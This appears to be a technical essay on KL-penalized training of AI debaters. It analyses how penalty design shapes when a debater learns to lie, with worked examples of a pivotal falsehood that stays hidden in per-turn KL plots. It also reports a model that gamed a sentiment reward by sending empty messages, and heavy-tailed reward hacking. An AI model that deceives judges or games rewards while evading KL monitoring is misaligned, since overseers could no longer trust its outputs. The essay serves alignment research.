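Suppose Alice has opened honestly and Bob can attack her answer in ten equally likely ways. Whichever he picks, a misleading reply raises her chance of winning by 0.3. The reference gives misleading replies 1% of the time, and τ is 0.05. This is the same as the earlier single-lie example, except that each decision now comes up in only a tenth of debates. Under a transcript-level KL penalty, training still leads Alice to mislead in about 80% of her replies. Under a plan-level KL penalty with the same τ, she misleads in 1.8% of them.

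### The effective temperature

The difference arises because opponent reach *y* multiplies Alice's expected payoff at a reply but not her plan-level penalty. In conditional-value units, the plan-level penalty therefore has the effective temperature τ/*y* derived earlier. Opponent reach multiplies both the payoff and the transcript-level penalty, so the transcript-level penalty has temperature τ everywhere. The stand-alone penalty has temperature τ by definition.

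| Opponent reach | Effective temperature, plan-level | Misleading replies, plan-level | Misleading replies, transcript-level or stand-alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 17% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 3.2% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.8% | 80% |
| 0.01 | 5 | 1.1% | 80% |

Alice speaks first, so opponent reach at her opening is 1. An opening lie that gains 0.3 therefore rises to 80% under all three penalties. With the plan-level penalty, a developer can't use one τ to constrain the opening and the replies equally. Raising τ to 0.5 would keep the opening lie at 1.8%, but it would also raise the effective temperature at the replies to 5, so training could hardly change them.

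Calculating the penalty over whole plans gives the same result. The reference misleads after all ten challenges with probability 0.01^10, so always choosing that plan has a KL divergence of 46 nats and a penalty of 2.3, compared with a gain of 0.3. Only one of the ten replies ever appears in a debate, so the transcript-level KL divergence for always misleading is 4.6 nats, which gives a penalty of 0.23.

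In the noisy-choice description of the plan-level solution, Ling and colleagues add Gumbel-distributed noise to each payoff. At τ = 0.05 the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.064. An opening lie changes a plan's payoff by 0.3, almost five standard deviations, while a different reply to one of the ten challenges changes it by only 0.03.

A penalty applied separately at each decision can have the same effect if the trainer uses the wrong values. *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (2020) defines a "counterfactual logit quantal response", in which a player applies the logit rule to counterfactual values at every information set. Agent quantal response uses expected payoffs instead. Counterfactual values already contain the factor *y*, so this rule also has an effective temperature of τ/*y*, although it still ignores later penalties.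 A developer who used a poker solver's counterfactual values in a stand-alone penalty would get 1.8% in the example, instead of the 80% that conditional values would give.

### A challenge of 200 tokens

Real challenges are sentences, and Bob can choose from far more than ten. Suppose he writes a 200-token message with an average surprisal of one nat per token. The probability of that exact message is about e^−200, or 1.4 × 10^−87, so the effective temperature at Alice's reply is about 4 × 10^85. Training multiplies her odds of misleading by a factor that first differs from one in the 87th decimal place.

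Even if Bob's message is only five tokens long, at one nat each, opponent reach is 0.7%, and training raises Alice's rate of misleading only from 1% to 1.04%. By turn five Bob has written two messages, so if each has 200 tokens at the same rate, opponent reach is e^−400. A literal plan-level penalty therefore lets training change Alice's opening but almost nothing she says afterwards.

Bob could make one wording common by always using it, but that would put him 200 nats from his own reference, for a penalty of 10, when payoffs differ by at most 1. So each individual wording stays rare, even if the objection it expresses comes up in every debate.

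### Protection or artefact

Freezing the later turns may help if the judge is unreliable and the reference replies honestly, because Alice then can't learn to give misleading rebuttals even if they are rewarded, but it also keeps her from learning to reply more honestly. Suppose that after a misleading opening and a challenge, the reference admits the error 10% of the time, and the judge is good enough that admitting it raises Alice's chance of winning by 0.3. Under the transcript-level penalty, she learns to admit it 98% of the time. The plan-level penalty keeps her at 17% if there are ten equally likely challenges, and at 10% if the challenges are 200 tokens long.

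A plan-level penalty also gives Bob a reason to use challenges that Alice answers badly. Suppose each side wins half the time after an ordinary challenge. After an unusual one, Alice wins 30% of the time, or 60% if she finds a certain true answer. The unusual challenge has a 1% chance under Bob's reference policy, and the true answer to it has a 1% chance under Alice's. With τ = 0.05 and a plan-level penalty on both players, Bob uses the unusual challenge 29% of the time in equilibrium, and Alice finds the answer to it 5% of the time. If each debater instead receives a transcript-level penalty for its own departures from its reference policy, Alice finds the answer 80% of the time, and Bob uses the challenge in only 0.4% of debates.

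In that example the freeze partly corrects itself, because Alice's effective temperature falls as Bob's challenge becomes more common. That correction can't happen when Bob spreads the same attack over a huge number of wordings.

The protection also depends on details of the reference that transcripts can't reveal. So far, the reference has chosen separately whether to mislead after each of the ten challenges. Another reference could draw a character before the debate, with a 1% chance of drawing one that misleads whatever the challenge. Both references produce the same transcripts with the same probabilities, but the second gives the plan "always mislead" a probability of 1% instead of 10^−20. If the trainer measures divergence from the second reference's actual distribution over plans, Alice misleads 80% of the time again. If it instead sums the local KL divergences, which treats the choices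 as separate, she misleads 1.8% of the time.

Neural networks raise a further problem because they use the same parameters after every prefix. Suppose Alice's network can't distinguish the ten challenges, so it must mislead at the same rate after each. The penalty then counts her local KL ten times while her expected gain stays at 0.3, so she still misleads 1.8% of the time. With e^200 equally likely wordings, the penalty counts her local KL e^200 times. Raising the rate of misleading replies from 1% to 1.1% produces a local divergence of about 0.00005 nats, which, multiplied by e^200, exceeds any possible reward by more than 80 orders of magnitude.

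The opening would then be frozen too. Any update to the network's opening also shifts its later replies slightly, unless it happens to leave them exactly unchanged, and even a tiny shift would incur a prohibitive penalty. Training would hardly increase the opening lie, which rises to 80% when each decision can be adjusted separately, but it would also teach hardly any of the useful behavior it was meant to.

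These results make the freeze look mostly like an artefact. Its strength depends on how many ways Bob can phrase an objection, which has little to do with how dangerous a lie in reply would be. A developer could group wordings by meaning, so that opponent reach is the probability of the objection rather than of its exact words. That would make the numbers reasonable, but the choice of groups would determine how much Alice can learn in her replies.

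The transcript-level penalty has no such dependence, but it also gives no extra protection after rare challenges. If those challenges seldom come up in training, Alice's replies to them may stay near the reference simply because they are rarely updated. This may not hold when replies to different challenges share parameters, since a habit of misleading learned on common challenges can carry over to rare ones.

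### Resuming a debate at turn five

Game theorists call the part of a game that follows a given point a subgame. When the transcript is public, a subgame starts from a particular transcript and otherwise keeps the rules of the original game. This suggests testing a penalty for consistency by checking, for example, whether one can work out how both players will continue a debate from turn five without knowing how likely the first four turns were.

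The stand-alone penalty passes because each choice depends only on conditional values, which come from play after that choice. The transcript-level penalty also passes, because the probability of reaching turn five multiplies every later payoff and penalty by the same amount.

Under the plan-level penalty, the rest of a debate can't be solved without information about the part already played. Each player's effective temperature at a turn is τ divided by the probability that the opponent's earlier choices lead there. Suppose τ is 0.05, and Alice's earlier choices lead to turn five with probability 0.1 and Bob's with probability 0.2. Alice's effective temperature there is 0.05/0.2, or 0.25, and Bob's is 0.05/0.1, or 0.5. Solving the rest of the debate requires both probabilities, which depend on strategies the solver may still be adjusting.

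This matters when a trainer saves unfinished debates and resumes training from them. Bob's earlier choices are fixed in a resumed debate, so opponent reach resets to 1. If the trainer computes the plan-level penalty inside the resumed debate, Alice's effective temperature falls back to 0.05, and a reply that misleads 3.2% of the time in the full solution misleads 80% of the time. The trainer can avoid this only by storing the original reach with each transcript and keeping it up to date. The transcript-level penalty gives the same solution for the remaining turns whether it is computed in the resumed debate or the full one.

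### Hidden statements and public beliefs

If the debaters write simultaneously or keep private reasoning from turn to turn, the public transcript isn't enough to define the rest of the game. In *Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2023) start a subgame from the public information so far and a probability distribution over the hidden histories consistent with it. Play from turn five then depends on how likely those histories are relative to one another, even under a penalty for which the overall chance of reaching turn five doesn't matter.

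For example, in a small cooperative game, Blue picks a side of a coin, Red picks without seeing Blue's choice, and both win if the sides match. If Blue picks heads with probability *p*, Red can win with probability at most max(*p*, 1 − *p*), and Red can't compute this without knowing *p*. In a game without hidden information, the value of the last move wouldn't depend on the probabilities with which earlier players chose their moves.

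One fix is for each player to publicly announce, throughout the game, what it would do for every piece of private information it might have. Everyone then updates a shared probability distribution over the hidden histories, called the public belief. This removes private uncertainty about policies, so the game can be solved like chess, one public belief at a time. Nayyar and co-workers showed in 2013 that this works when all players have the same payoff. In a zero-sum game, however, the solution may include strategies that lose badly once the players stop announcing their policies.

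Sokota and colleagues illustrate the failure with rock-paper-scissors in which any win or loss counts double if either player picks scissors. The only Nash equilibrium has both players choosing rock 40%, paper 40% and scissors 20% of the time. In the version where the first player announces a strategy before play, they announce this mixture. Every reply to it averages zero for the second player, so always choosing rock is as good as anything else. The first player can't punish this by switching to paper, because the second player would hear the new announcement and adapt. Without announcements, a second player who always chooses rock loses every time the first player chooses paper.

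In another game, both players' equilibrium strategies are as exploitable as possible. Red secretly decides whether to rig a game of matching pennies. Blue can then opt out for a payoff of zero or pick a side. In a fair game Blue wins if the sides match, and in a rigged game Red always wins. Blue's only safe strategy is to opt out. But the announced version has an equilibrium in which Red keeps the game fair, Blue picks each side half the time and Red always picks heads. Without announcements, a Red player who rigs the game beats this Blue every time, and a Blue player who picks heads beats this Red every time.

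The problem comes from ties between best replies, which a penalty can remove. Sokota and colleagues call an objective "uniqueness guaranteeing" if it gives exactly one equilibrium in every subgame, whatever the distribution over hidden histories. They show in Theorem 5.3 that, under such an objective, an equilibrium of the announced game gives the equilibrium of the original game.

The proof works forward from the first decision. The first player's opening rule in the announced game must belong to some equilibrium of the original game, which has only one. Suppose equilibrium play reaches a subgame with positive probability. If the overall equilibrium were not also an equilibrium there, one player could do better by changing strategy only within the subgame, and would then do better in the whole game too. So the overall equilibrium, restricted to the subgame, is the subgame's unique equilibrium,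 and the same argument applies to the next decision.

In the modified rock-paper-scissors game, a penalty with a uniform reference and a temperature of 0.1 moves the equilibrium to about 41% rock, 39% paper and 20% scissors. The second player now has only one best reply, which is this same mixture. When the team solved this game numerically without a penalty, the policies became unexploitable in the announced game but stayed highly exploitable in the original. A fixed penalty reduced exploitability in the original game but left it above zero, while a penalty that shrank during training brought it toward zero. The team found the same pattern in Kuhn poker.

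A second advantage is that the equilibrium policy changes continuously with the beliefs when the penalty is continuous. Without a penalty, a player in matching pennies should switch completely from one side of the coin to the other as the opponent's probability of heads crosses one half. When a debater must guess its opponent's private reasoning, continuity means a small error in the guess changes the best reply only slightly.

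### Which penalties satisfy the conditions

Theorem 5.3 applies only when the objective is the average, over playthroughs, of a sum with one term per move. Each term may depend on the history, the action taken and the acting player's whole probability distribution at that move. Alice maximizes this objective and Bob minimizes it.

The transcript-level penalty has this form if Alice also receives credit for Bob's penalties. It is the main example in the paper by Sokota and colleagues. They cite an earlier proof by Perolat and colleagues that its equilibrium is unique at any positive temperature, as long as the reference gives every action some probability.

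If each debater is penalized only for its own KL divergence, the two players no longer share one objective, and the theorem doesn't apply. With a public transcript, solving backwards from the end still gives a unique equilibrium and passes the turn-five test. With simultaneous statements, the equilibrium may not be unique. The earlier game where the debaters picked topics had three equilibria.

The plan-level penalty doesn't fit the definition, even though its equilibrium in the full game is unique. If Bob never makes a certain challenge, no playthrough contains Alice's answer to it, so an average over playthroughs can't depend on how she would have answered. But the plan-level KL still includes that answer, weighted only by Alice's own reach. Writing the penalty as an average over playthroughs would mean dividing by opponent reach, which depends on Bob's earlier policy, and the definition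 doesn't allow a term to depend on that.

The stand-alone penalty passes the turn-five test, but it isn't an objective of this kind either, because it sets a separate trade-off at each decision and leaves out later penalties. The theorem's guarantee therefore doesn't apply when a trainer uses this penalty in a debate with hidden statements.

A solution with the right form may still not be close to a Nash equilibrium of the original debate. Sokota and colleagues show that the exploitability of the transcript-level solution, averaged over both players, is at most τ T ln(1/ε), where T is the number of moves and ε is the lowest probability the reference gives to any action. With τ = 0.05, five moves and ε = 0.01, the bound is 1.15, which is more than any strategy could lose when payoffs run from 0 to 1. Lowering the bound to 0.01 would require a τ of about 0.0004, which is far too low to prevent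 a lie that the judge rewards.

### Rare moves as the temperature goes to zero

A Nash equilibrium puts few limits on replies to moves that never happen. Alice can deter Bob from challenging her by planning a reply that would hurt them both, because if he never challenges, she never has to carry it out. Sequential equilibrium is one of several refinements that exclude such empty threats. It requires every choice to be best at every information set, reached or not, given beliefs that are the limit of beliefs under strategies that use every action. With any of the three penalties, a reference that uses every action keeps all of Alice's information sets reachable, but her replies at the rarest ones may not become best replies as τ goes to zero.

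Under the stand-alone penalty, the odds of an inferior reply contain a factor exp(−loss/τ), where the loss is in value conditional on reaching the information set. The odds therefore vanish as τ approaches zero, however rarely play reaches that set. *Computing sequential equilibria using agent quantal response equilibria* (2010) states the general result that the limit of any convergent sequence of agent quantal response equilibria is a sequential equilibrium. It also gives a practical way to follow the sequence using logarithms of the action probabilities, which stay manageable when the probabilities become tiny.

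Games often have several sequential equilibria. McKelvey and Palfrey showed in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* that the logit version of quantal response equilibrium selects one of them in almost all games. In experiments on signalling games, where one player's move can reveal private information, this selection predicted patterns of behaviour even when it conflicted with a standard refinement.

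The transcript-level penalty has the same kind of limit as τ falls toward zero. Unlike the stand-alone penalty, it also takes into account the penalties for later departures from the reference, but in a debate of fixed length with a fixed reference, these total at most a constant times τ. The soft values therefore approach ordinary payoffs at every information set, and the replies again become best replies.

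The plan-level penalty behaves differently because τ/*y* need not fall when τ does. Suppose Bob's reference challenges half the time, but a challenge lowers his chance of winning by 0.1 if Alice replies honestly and by 0.4 if she misleads. Her reference misleads 1% of the time. As the temperature falls, Bob abandons the challenge so quickly that Alice's effective temperature rises:

| τ | Bob challenges | Alice's effective temperature | She misleads, plan-level | She misleads, transcript-level |
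|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11% | 0.46 | 1.9% | 80% |
| 0.01 | 1 in 30,000 | 300 | 1.0% | over 99.9% |

In the limit, Alice gives the reference's reply, however much she would gain from another. This can happen only if the challenge loses for Bob even against the reference's reply, because otherwise he would keep using it and her effective temperature would fall. In this example, the judge rewards a misleading reply but the reference prefers the honest one, so Alice gives the honest reply. If the judge instead rewarded a candid reply, Alice would still give whatever less candid reply the reference prefers.

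In *A Sequence-Form Path-Following Method for Selecting Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria*, Hou, Cao and colleagues (2026) work with a related refinement, Selten's normal-form perfect equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each player's plan remains a best reply along some sequence of opponents' strategies that use every plan and converge to the equilibrium. The researchers note that the limits of standard quantal response over plans need not have this property. The example above shows how it can fail. Replying honestly to a bad challenge loses only *y* × 0.3 at the level of plans, so a temperature well above that leaves the inferior plan with substantial probability.

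The remedy is to stop *y* from vanishing faster than the temperature. Cao and co-workers developed a variant that does this, and Hou and colleagues translated it into sequence form. Each player calculates payoffs against an opponent who sometimes trembles, meaning that the opponent plays a plan drawn from a fixed distribution that gives every plan positive probability. As a parameter *t* falls from 1 to 0, the chance of a tremble falls in proportion to *t*, while the temperature, *c*/(1 − *c*) with *c* = exp(1 − 1/*t*), falls much faster. A KL penalty towards a reference that also gives every plan positive probability applies throughout. Every limit point as *t* goes to zero is normal-form perfect.

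Suppose trembles produce Bob's losing challenge with probability 0.01*t*. At *t* = 0.1, opponent reach is about 0.001 and the temperature is 0.00012, so Alice's effective temperature is 0.12 and she misleads 10% of the time. At *t* = 0.05, the effective temperature is about 0.00001 and she misleads almost always, so the trembles have undone the freeze.

This variant takes much less computation in sequence form, provided the reference chooses independently at each decision. In the smallest three-player games that Hou and colleagues generated, their main sequence-form method took a median of 8 seconds, compared with 340 for the version that lists plans. The latter failed on every game in the six larger configurations. All of these games are tiny, and the sequence-form method still failed on 70% of those with the most actions.

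Normal-form perfection is weaker than sequential equilibrium in one way that matters for long debates. When Bob trembles, he picks a whole plan by mistake, including what he says later. If he makes a challenge so bad that only a tremble would produce it, Alice's reply is best against the later moves in the trembling plans, which may be poor. Her reply can therefore be a mistake if Bob would recover and argue well from turn four onwards. Sequential equilibrium instead requires her reply to be best against the continuation he would actually choose.

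## Where in a long debate the dishonest moves fall

A debater can depart from an honest reference a lot in one message or a little in every message. The transcript-level penalty is the closest of the three to ordinary language-model training. Under it, the outcome depends on the payoff of each line of play relative to how unlikely that line is under the reference. One big false claim that Alice then stands by can easily beat a series of smaller lies, even if each small lie is far more likely under the reference.

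### The odds of a dishonest line

Suppose Bob's replies are deterministic, so that every message of Alice's has one known answer. A line is the full sequence of messages she sends, and it fixes the whole transcript. This is the single-answer problem again, with Bob's text inserted at known points. Let ρ(*z*) be the probability that the reference sends all the messages in line *z*, and R(*z*) Alice's chance of winning with it. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a proof that the penalized optimum over whole trajectories is proportional to ρ(*z*) exp(R(*z*)/τ). For a dishonest line *d* and an honest line *h*, the normalizing constant cancels from the ratio:

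ln( π*(*d*) / π*(*h*) ) = ln( ρ(*d*) / ρ(*h*) ) + ( R(*d*) − R(*h*) ) / τ.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the same optimum as a Bayesian update with the reference as the prior. The first term is then the prior log odds of the dishonest line, and the payoff gain is the evidence.

In an invented debate, Alice speaks six times. The honest line wins half the time and two dishonest lines each win 90% of the time, so dishonesty gains 0.4, which is equivalent to 8 nats at τ = 0.05. In the first dishonest line, Alice opens with a pivotal falsehood that has a reference probability of 0.01, then defends it in the other five turns, each time with a reference probability of 0.9. In the second, she tells a new falsehood in every turn, each with a reference probability of 0.1.

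| | One falsehood, five defences | Six separate falsehoods |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the reference | 0.01 × 0.9^5 | 0.1^6 |
| Cost | 5.1 nats | 13.8 nats |
| Gain divided by τ | 8 nats | 8 nats |
| Odds against the honest line | about 18 to 1 | about 0.003 to 1 |

The last figure assumes that the reference policy is almost certain to follow the honest line. But a reference policy with a 10% chance of telling each of six falsehoods is honest throughout in only 53% of debates, and correcting for this raises the odds to 0.006.

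A dishonest line is more likely than the honest one whenever its gain per nat exceeds τ, which is 0.05 here. The pivotal falsehood gains 0.078 per nat and the six separate ones gain 0.029, so only the pivotal falsehood is more likely than the honest line. Departures therefore concentrate where the gain per nat is highest.

If those are the only lines worth playing, Alice takes the pivotal one about 95% of the time. Her KL divergence from the reference is then 4.7 nats, with 4.2 from the opening and 0.5 from the five defences combined. Someone looking for dishonesty in a plot of KL by turn would see a spike at the opening, then five turns where Alice looks much like the reference even though she is defending a lie in each.

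According to an identity in *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026), any policy's penalized reward falls short of the optimum by τ times its expected KL divergence from the optimal policy. This shortfall roughly indicates how strongly training pushes towards each line. For a debater that always plays the honest line, it is 0.147 if the pivotal falsehood is available, and only 0.0003 if the six-falsehood line is the only alternative.

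### Small lies that pay separately

The six falsehoods do so badly partly because they help Alice only if she tells all six. If each one instead raised her chance of winning by a sixth of 0.4, or about 0.067, whatever she said elsewhere, she could decide on each separately. That gain is worth 1.33 nats, which would multiply the odds of each falsehood by 3.8 and raise its rate from 10% to 30%.

The odds of all six against none are still 0.006. But Alice now tells 1.8 falsehoods per debate on average, compared with 0.6 for the reference, and 88% of her debates contain at least one. The log-odds formula doesn't reflect this increase because it compares only two particular lines, and there are 63 ways to tell at least one of six falsehoods.

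Whether lies cluster in one place therefore depends on how the judge decides. If one claim settles the verdict, the penalty favours a single falsehood at that claim. If the judge adds up impressions, the penalty stays low when the debater modestly raises the probability of every falsehood that is already fairly likely under the reference policy.

### When Bob's replies are random

When Bob's replies are random, the formula for whole lines would reweight his choices too, as in the earlier example with two challenges, and the error can be large. Suppose a false opening wins if Bob misses the flaw and loses if he finds it, and each happens half the time. The honest opening also wins half the time, so the two are equally good. If the reference opens falsely 1% of the time, Alice, the penalized debater, should too. But the formula, applied to whole transcripts, values the false opening at 0.965,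 as though Alice could make Bob miss the flaw, so she opens falsely 99% of the time.

*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) describes this as risk-seeking behaviour, which arises when one conditions random dynamics on success along with the agent's own actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the optimism an artifact of exact inference. The log-odds formula still works one turn at a time, with the averaged soft values from earlier in place of R. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) likewise defines values stage by stage for agents that receive outside observations between their turns. (Under a plan-level penalty, random wordings would also freeze Alice's later turns, so she would defend a false opening about as often as the reference does.)

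If all of Bob's randomness comes after Alice's last message, she has no choices left, so the formula for lines still holds with her average chance of winning. Suppose Bob gets the last word, and exposing the pivotal falsehood cuts Alice's chance of winning from 0.9 to 0.1. If he exposes it a tenth of the time, her odds of lying fall from 18:1 to 3.6:1. They fall to 0.7:1 if he exposes it a fifth of the time, and if he exposes it half the time, lying gains her nothing and she lies no more than the reference does.

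If Alice speaks last, Bob can't answer a falsehood in her final message, and she never has to defend it. With a reference probability of 1% and a gain of 0.3, the odds are 4 to 1 that she tells it. Those odds are higher than for the pivotal opening lie with a one-in-five chance of exposure, even though the opening lie gains more when it works. A capable opponent may therefore move dishonesty towards the end of the debate instead of removing it.

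### An opponent who adapts

In self-play Bob also learns, and the gain from lying depends on how often Alice lies. Suppose he can't tell a false opening from a true one without spending his last message on a check. Checking a false opening cuts Alice's chance of winning by 0.8, as before. Checking a true one wastes the message and raises her chance by 0.05. If Bob has no penalty of his own, he is indifferent between checking and not checking when Alice lies 5.9% of the time. He would always check if she lied more than that, and never if she lied less.

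When the reference tells the falsehood 1% of the time, Bob checks 33% of openings in equilibrium and Alice lies in 5.9% of them. Lowering the reference's rate to 0.1% reduces Bob's checking to 20% of openings but leaves Alice's lying at 5.9%. A developer who wanted fewer lies from this pair would do better to make checks easier or more decisive.

Bob's KL penalty does little to stop him from refuting a lie when a decisive refutation exists. A gain of 0.8 is worth 16 nats, so at the optimum he would give a refutation with a reference probability of one in a million about 90% of the time. But training samples would almost never include a reply that rare, and there may be no refutation of an obfuscated argument for him to find. In both cases the gain from the lie stays high, and only Alice's penalty discourages her from telling it.

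### What the reference does after a falsehood

The pivotal lie is cheap because the reference defends it. Keeping the opening probability at 1% and changing only the chance of a defence in each of the five later turns gives:

| Reference defends the falsehood | Cost of the line | Odds against the honest line |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 4.6 nats | 30 to 1 |
| 90% of the time | 5.1 nats | 18 to 1 |
| 50% of the time | 8.1 nats | 0.9 to 1 |
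| 10% of the time | 16.1 nats | 0.0003 to 1 |

Going from 90% to 50% has the same effect as making the false opening 19 times rarer. As in the earlier false-opening example, the transcript-level penalty makes these later penalties count when Alice chooses her opening, so a reference that readily admits mistakes deters the first lie as well as the later ones.

Language models often don't admit mistakes. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 would state a wrong answer and then support it with further false claims. Asked separately, ChatGPT could identify 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 87%, so ignorance doesn't explain most of them. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang and Jia, 2025) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on wrong answers that contradicted the model's own replies to other questions.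 The models spontaneously took back between 1.5% and 26% of these answers. If the same rates held in each of five turns, never retracting would add between 0.1 and 1.5 nats of KL divergence in total.

This test is only a rough guide to debate, because nobody challenged the models. A challenge could make the reference model more likely to reconsider, though a prompt telling it to win could have the opposite effect.

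The format of the transcript may also matter. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. Across 14 open models, the chance of reaching the right answer was on average 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's own reply. With that average drop, a model that corrects 90% of errors in user messages would correct 32% of its own. In a debate, defending an earlier falsehood would then add 0.4 nats of KL per turn if the software presents Alice's past messages as the model's own, and 2.3 nats if it presents them as a quoted transcript. Nobody seems to have measured this for debaters, but it would be easy to check before choosing a format.

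*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured how one unsupported claim affects the next in long factual answers. In the smallest Qwen3 model tested, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported if it followed an unsupported claim rather than a supported one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 1.71 times as likely. The pattern held within answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, which controls for topic difficulty. In KL terms, a first falsehood lowers the penalty for the next by up to ln 1.71, or 0.54 nats. Larger models made fewer unsupported claims to begin with, so this reduction applied to a higher initial penalty. The paper is a single-author preprint about errors, not deliberate lies, and 8 billion parameters is small by current standards.

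Bob may have a related weakness. *MM-Snowball* (2026) describes conversations about images in which an attacker's question presupposes something that isn't in the image. Models tend to stay consistent with the false history instead of checking the image again. If Bob accepts Alice's false premise in the same way, he will argue about its consequences without challenging it.

Reasoning models may behave better than most of the models in these tests. Yang and Jia excluded them because they frequently retract. Tsui traced the difference to training data, finding that most ordinary fine-tuning examples contain no correction markers such as "wait" or "however", whereas examples generated by reasoning models contain dozens. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of error correction cut the gap by 76%. A developer could prepare the reference model the same way before debate training. Judging by the table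 above, this might help more than further reducing the reference model's rate of false openings.

### Style uses up KL too

The log ratios add up over every token, including those where the change has nothing to do with honesty. Suppose training makes Alice slightly more assertive, which adds 0.02 nats per token. Over six messages of 300 tokens, that comes to 36 nats, seven times the KL from the pivotal lie. A debater that has changed only its tone can therefore have a larger total KL than one that has learned to tell a single well-placed lie.

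With a fixed temperature, style and dishonesty don't compete if their effects on the payoff add, so Alice adopts each change that is worth its KL penalty. They do compete if the trainer fixes a total KL budget and lets the temperature adjust, because a persuasive style then leaves less of the budget for lying. This reduces lying less than one might hope. For a lie with 1% probability under the reference, reducing the available KL from 4.15 nats to 2 lowers its probability only from 95% to 58%, because the last few points of probability require the most KL.

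Raising τ to stop the lie also penalizes every other deviation from the reference policy. According to *ARMOR*, a coefficient of 1 penalizes all deviations uniformly, so a debater trained that strictly would improve little at arguing.

### A fixed budget and an imitated reference

So far, we have treated ρ(*d*) as known. In practice, the reference is a model trained to imitate people, and it may give a bad line a much higher probability than those people would. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, BUT DON'T DO ANYTHING I WOULDN'T DO* that this makes KL limits unreliable for a sufficiently capable agent.

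Part of the problem is that KL divergence has no triangle inequality. Suppose honest people never tell a certain lie and the imitator gives it a probability of 0.5%. The imitator is a good model of the people, and a debater that copies the imitator exactly has a KL divergence of zero from it. Yet the debater's divergence from the people is infinite, because it sometimes tells that lie.

Their main theorem is that after an event that has never occurred before, there is a policy that gets almost as much reward as possible for the rest of the agent's life while keeping its total KL divergence from the imitator small. The limit on that divergence depends on how many bits it takes to describe the reward function, the event and one number related to the target reward, plus a small constant. It does not depend on how the people behaved or on how long the agent acts afterwards.

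The proof adds a switch to each of the imitator's hypotheses about the people. The new hypothesis makes the same predictions as the original until the event happens, then predicts reward-seeking behaviour. If describing the switch takes *k* extra bits, the new hypothesis starts with at least 2^(−*k*) times the weight of the original. Both predict the same data before the event, so the ratio of their weights doesn't change until then. The imitator must therefore always assign some probability to the switched behaviour, and an agent can move to that behaviour by incurring the KL penalty for the switch once. More training data helps extremely slowly, because there are still simple events that have never happened.

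The theorem makes strong assumptions. Its imitator is Solomonoff induction, an idealized Bayesian predictor that nobody can run. It considers every computable hypothesis and favours those with short programs. The theorem also shows only that a suitable policy exists, and training might not find it. The result is worrying only where nearly maximal reward is bad, and in a debate where honest play wins, a policy that gets close to the maximum could be honest.

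The argument is stronger where the judge makes mistakes. Debate is meant for questions that people can't check, so training data will often lack close precedents, and "say whatever wins the vote" is a strategy that takes few words to describe. The pivotal lie has the same structure, with a large KL penalty at the opening and a small one for each later turn that keeps up the lie.

Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. One copy played a teacher and was trained by reinforcement learning, with the reward being the positive sentiment of replies from another copy that played a student. Each episode lasted 256 tokens and had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats. They first tried an ordinary per-token penalty but couldn't tune it, because either a high-reward strategy outweighed the penalty or the agent learned nothing.

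The teacher learned to send empty messages because they tended to get empty replies, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With a budget of 20 nats, it could do this reliably, and it also switched from double to single spacing to fit more turns into an episode. With 10 nats, it sent empty messages only some of the time. In both cases it used most of its budget on the first few empty messages, after which the base model itself assigned a higher probability to more of them.

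In longer episodes with the same total KL budget, empty messages were about as frequent in the 10-nat case and more frequent in the 20-nat case, even though the average KL per token had fallen. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to think about total KL instead of KL per token. A small average per token therefore doesn't show that a long debate is honest. The pivotal lie and its five defences would use just over half of a 10-nat budget.

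The experiment confirms part of the argument, that an agent can push an imitator into a simple pattern and then stay there with little KL penalty. It doesn't show that the best available policy will be simple in general, as the team acknowledges. Silence is also very different from deception, and the student didn't learn to resist.

One proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the people being imitated, gives each action the lowest probability that any of the models assigns, and asks for help with the remaining probability. If the set includes the true model of the people, any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is within the same budget of the people. In that case, the policy would never tell a lie that an honest debater would never tell. Nobody yet knows how to approximate such an imitator efficiently.

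### Very small divergence, very large reward

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask when a KL penalty keeps optimization useful if the reward is a model's true usefulness plus an error. The answer depends on how often the reference policy produces outputs with extreme errors. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential, a policy can earn arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence from the reference arbitrarily close to zero, while being no more useful than the reference.

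For example, suppose the reference exceeds a reward of *t* with probability 1/*t*². A policy that does so with probability 1/*t* gains about 1 in average reward. Its KL divergence from the reference is 0.006 nats at *t* = 1,000 and only 0.00001 at *t* = 1,000,000. Almost every transcript is unchanged, and the entire gain comes from one output in a thousand or a million.

Kwa and colleagues' version of the result for language models assumes that each token only extends the text and that the reward depends only on the finished text. A debate against a deterministic Bob fits those assumptions, but its payoff usually doesn't have heavy tails, because a chance of winning lies between 0 and 1. They note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophe. By Pinsker's inequality, raising the chance of winning by 0.4 takes at least 0.32 nats of KL divergence, however cleverly Alice chooses her lies.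 The heavy-tail result would matter more for a trainer who rewarded debaters with an unbounded score, such as the raw output of a reward model.

Evidence from two open reward models is mildly reassuring. Their scores looked light-tailed in most tests, though one result on random text was ambiguous. When the researchers searched for text that the larger model would score very highly, the best result was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only two or three hundredths. But their positive results hold only if a reward model's errors are independent of usefulness, and they expect that real errors are not. They also expect that future reward models could have heavier tails.

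### Where fine-tuning changes a model

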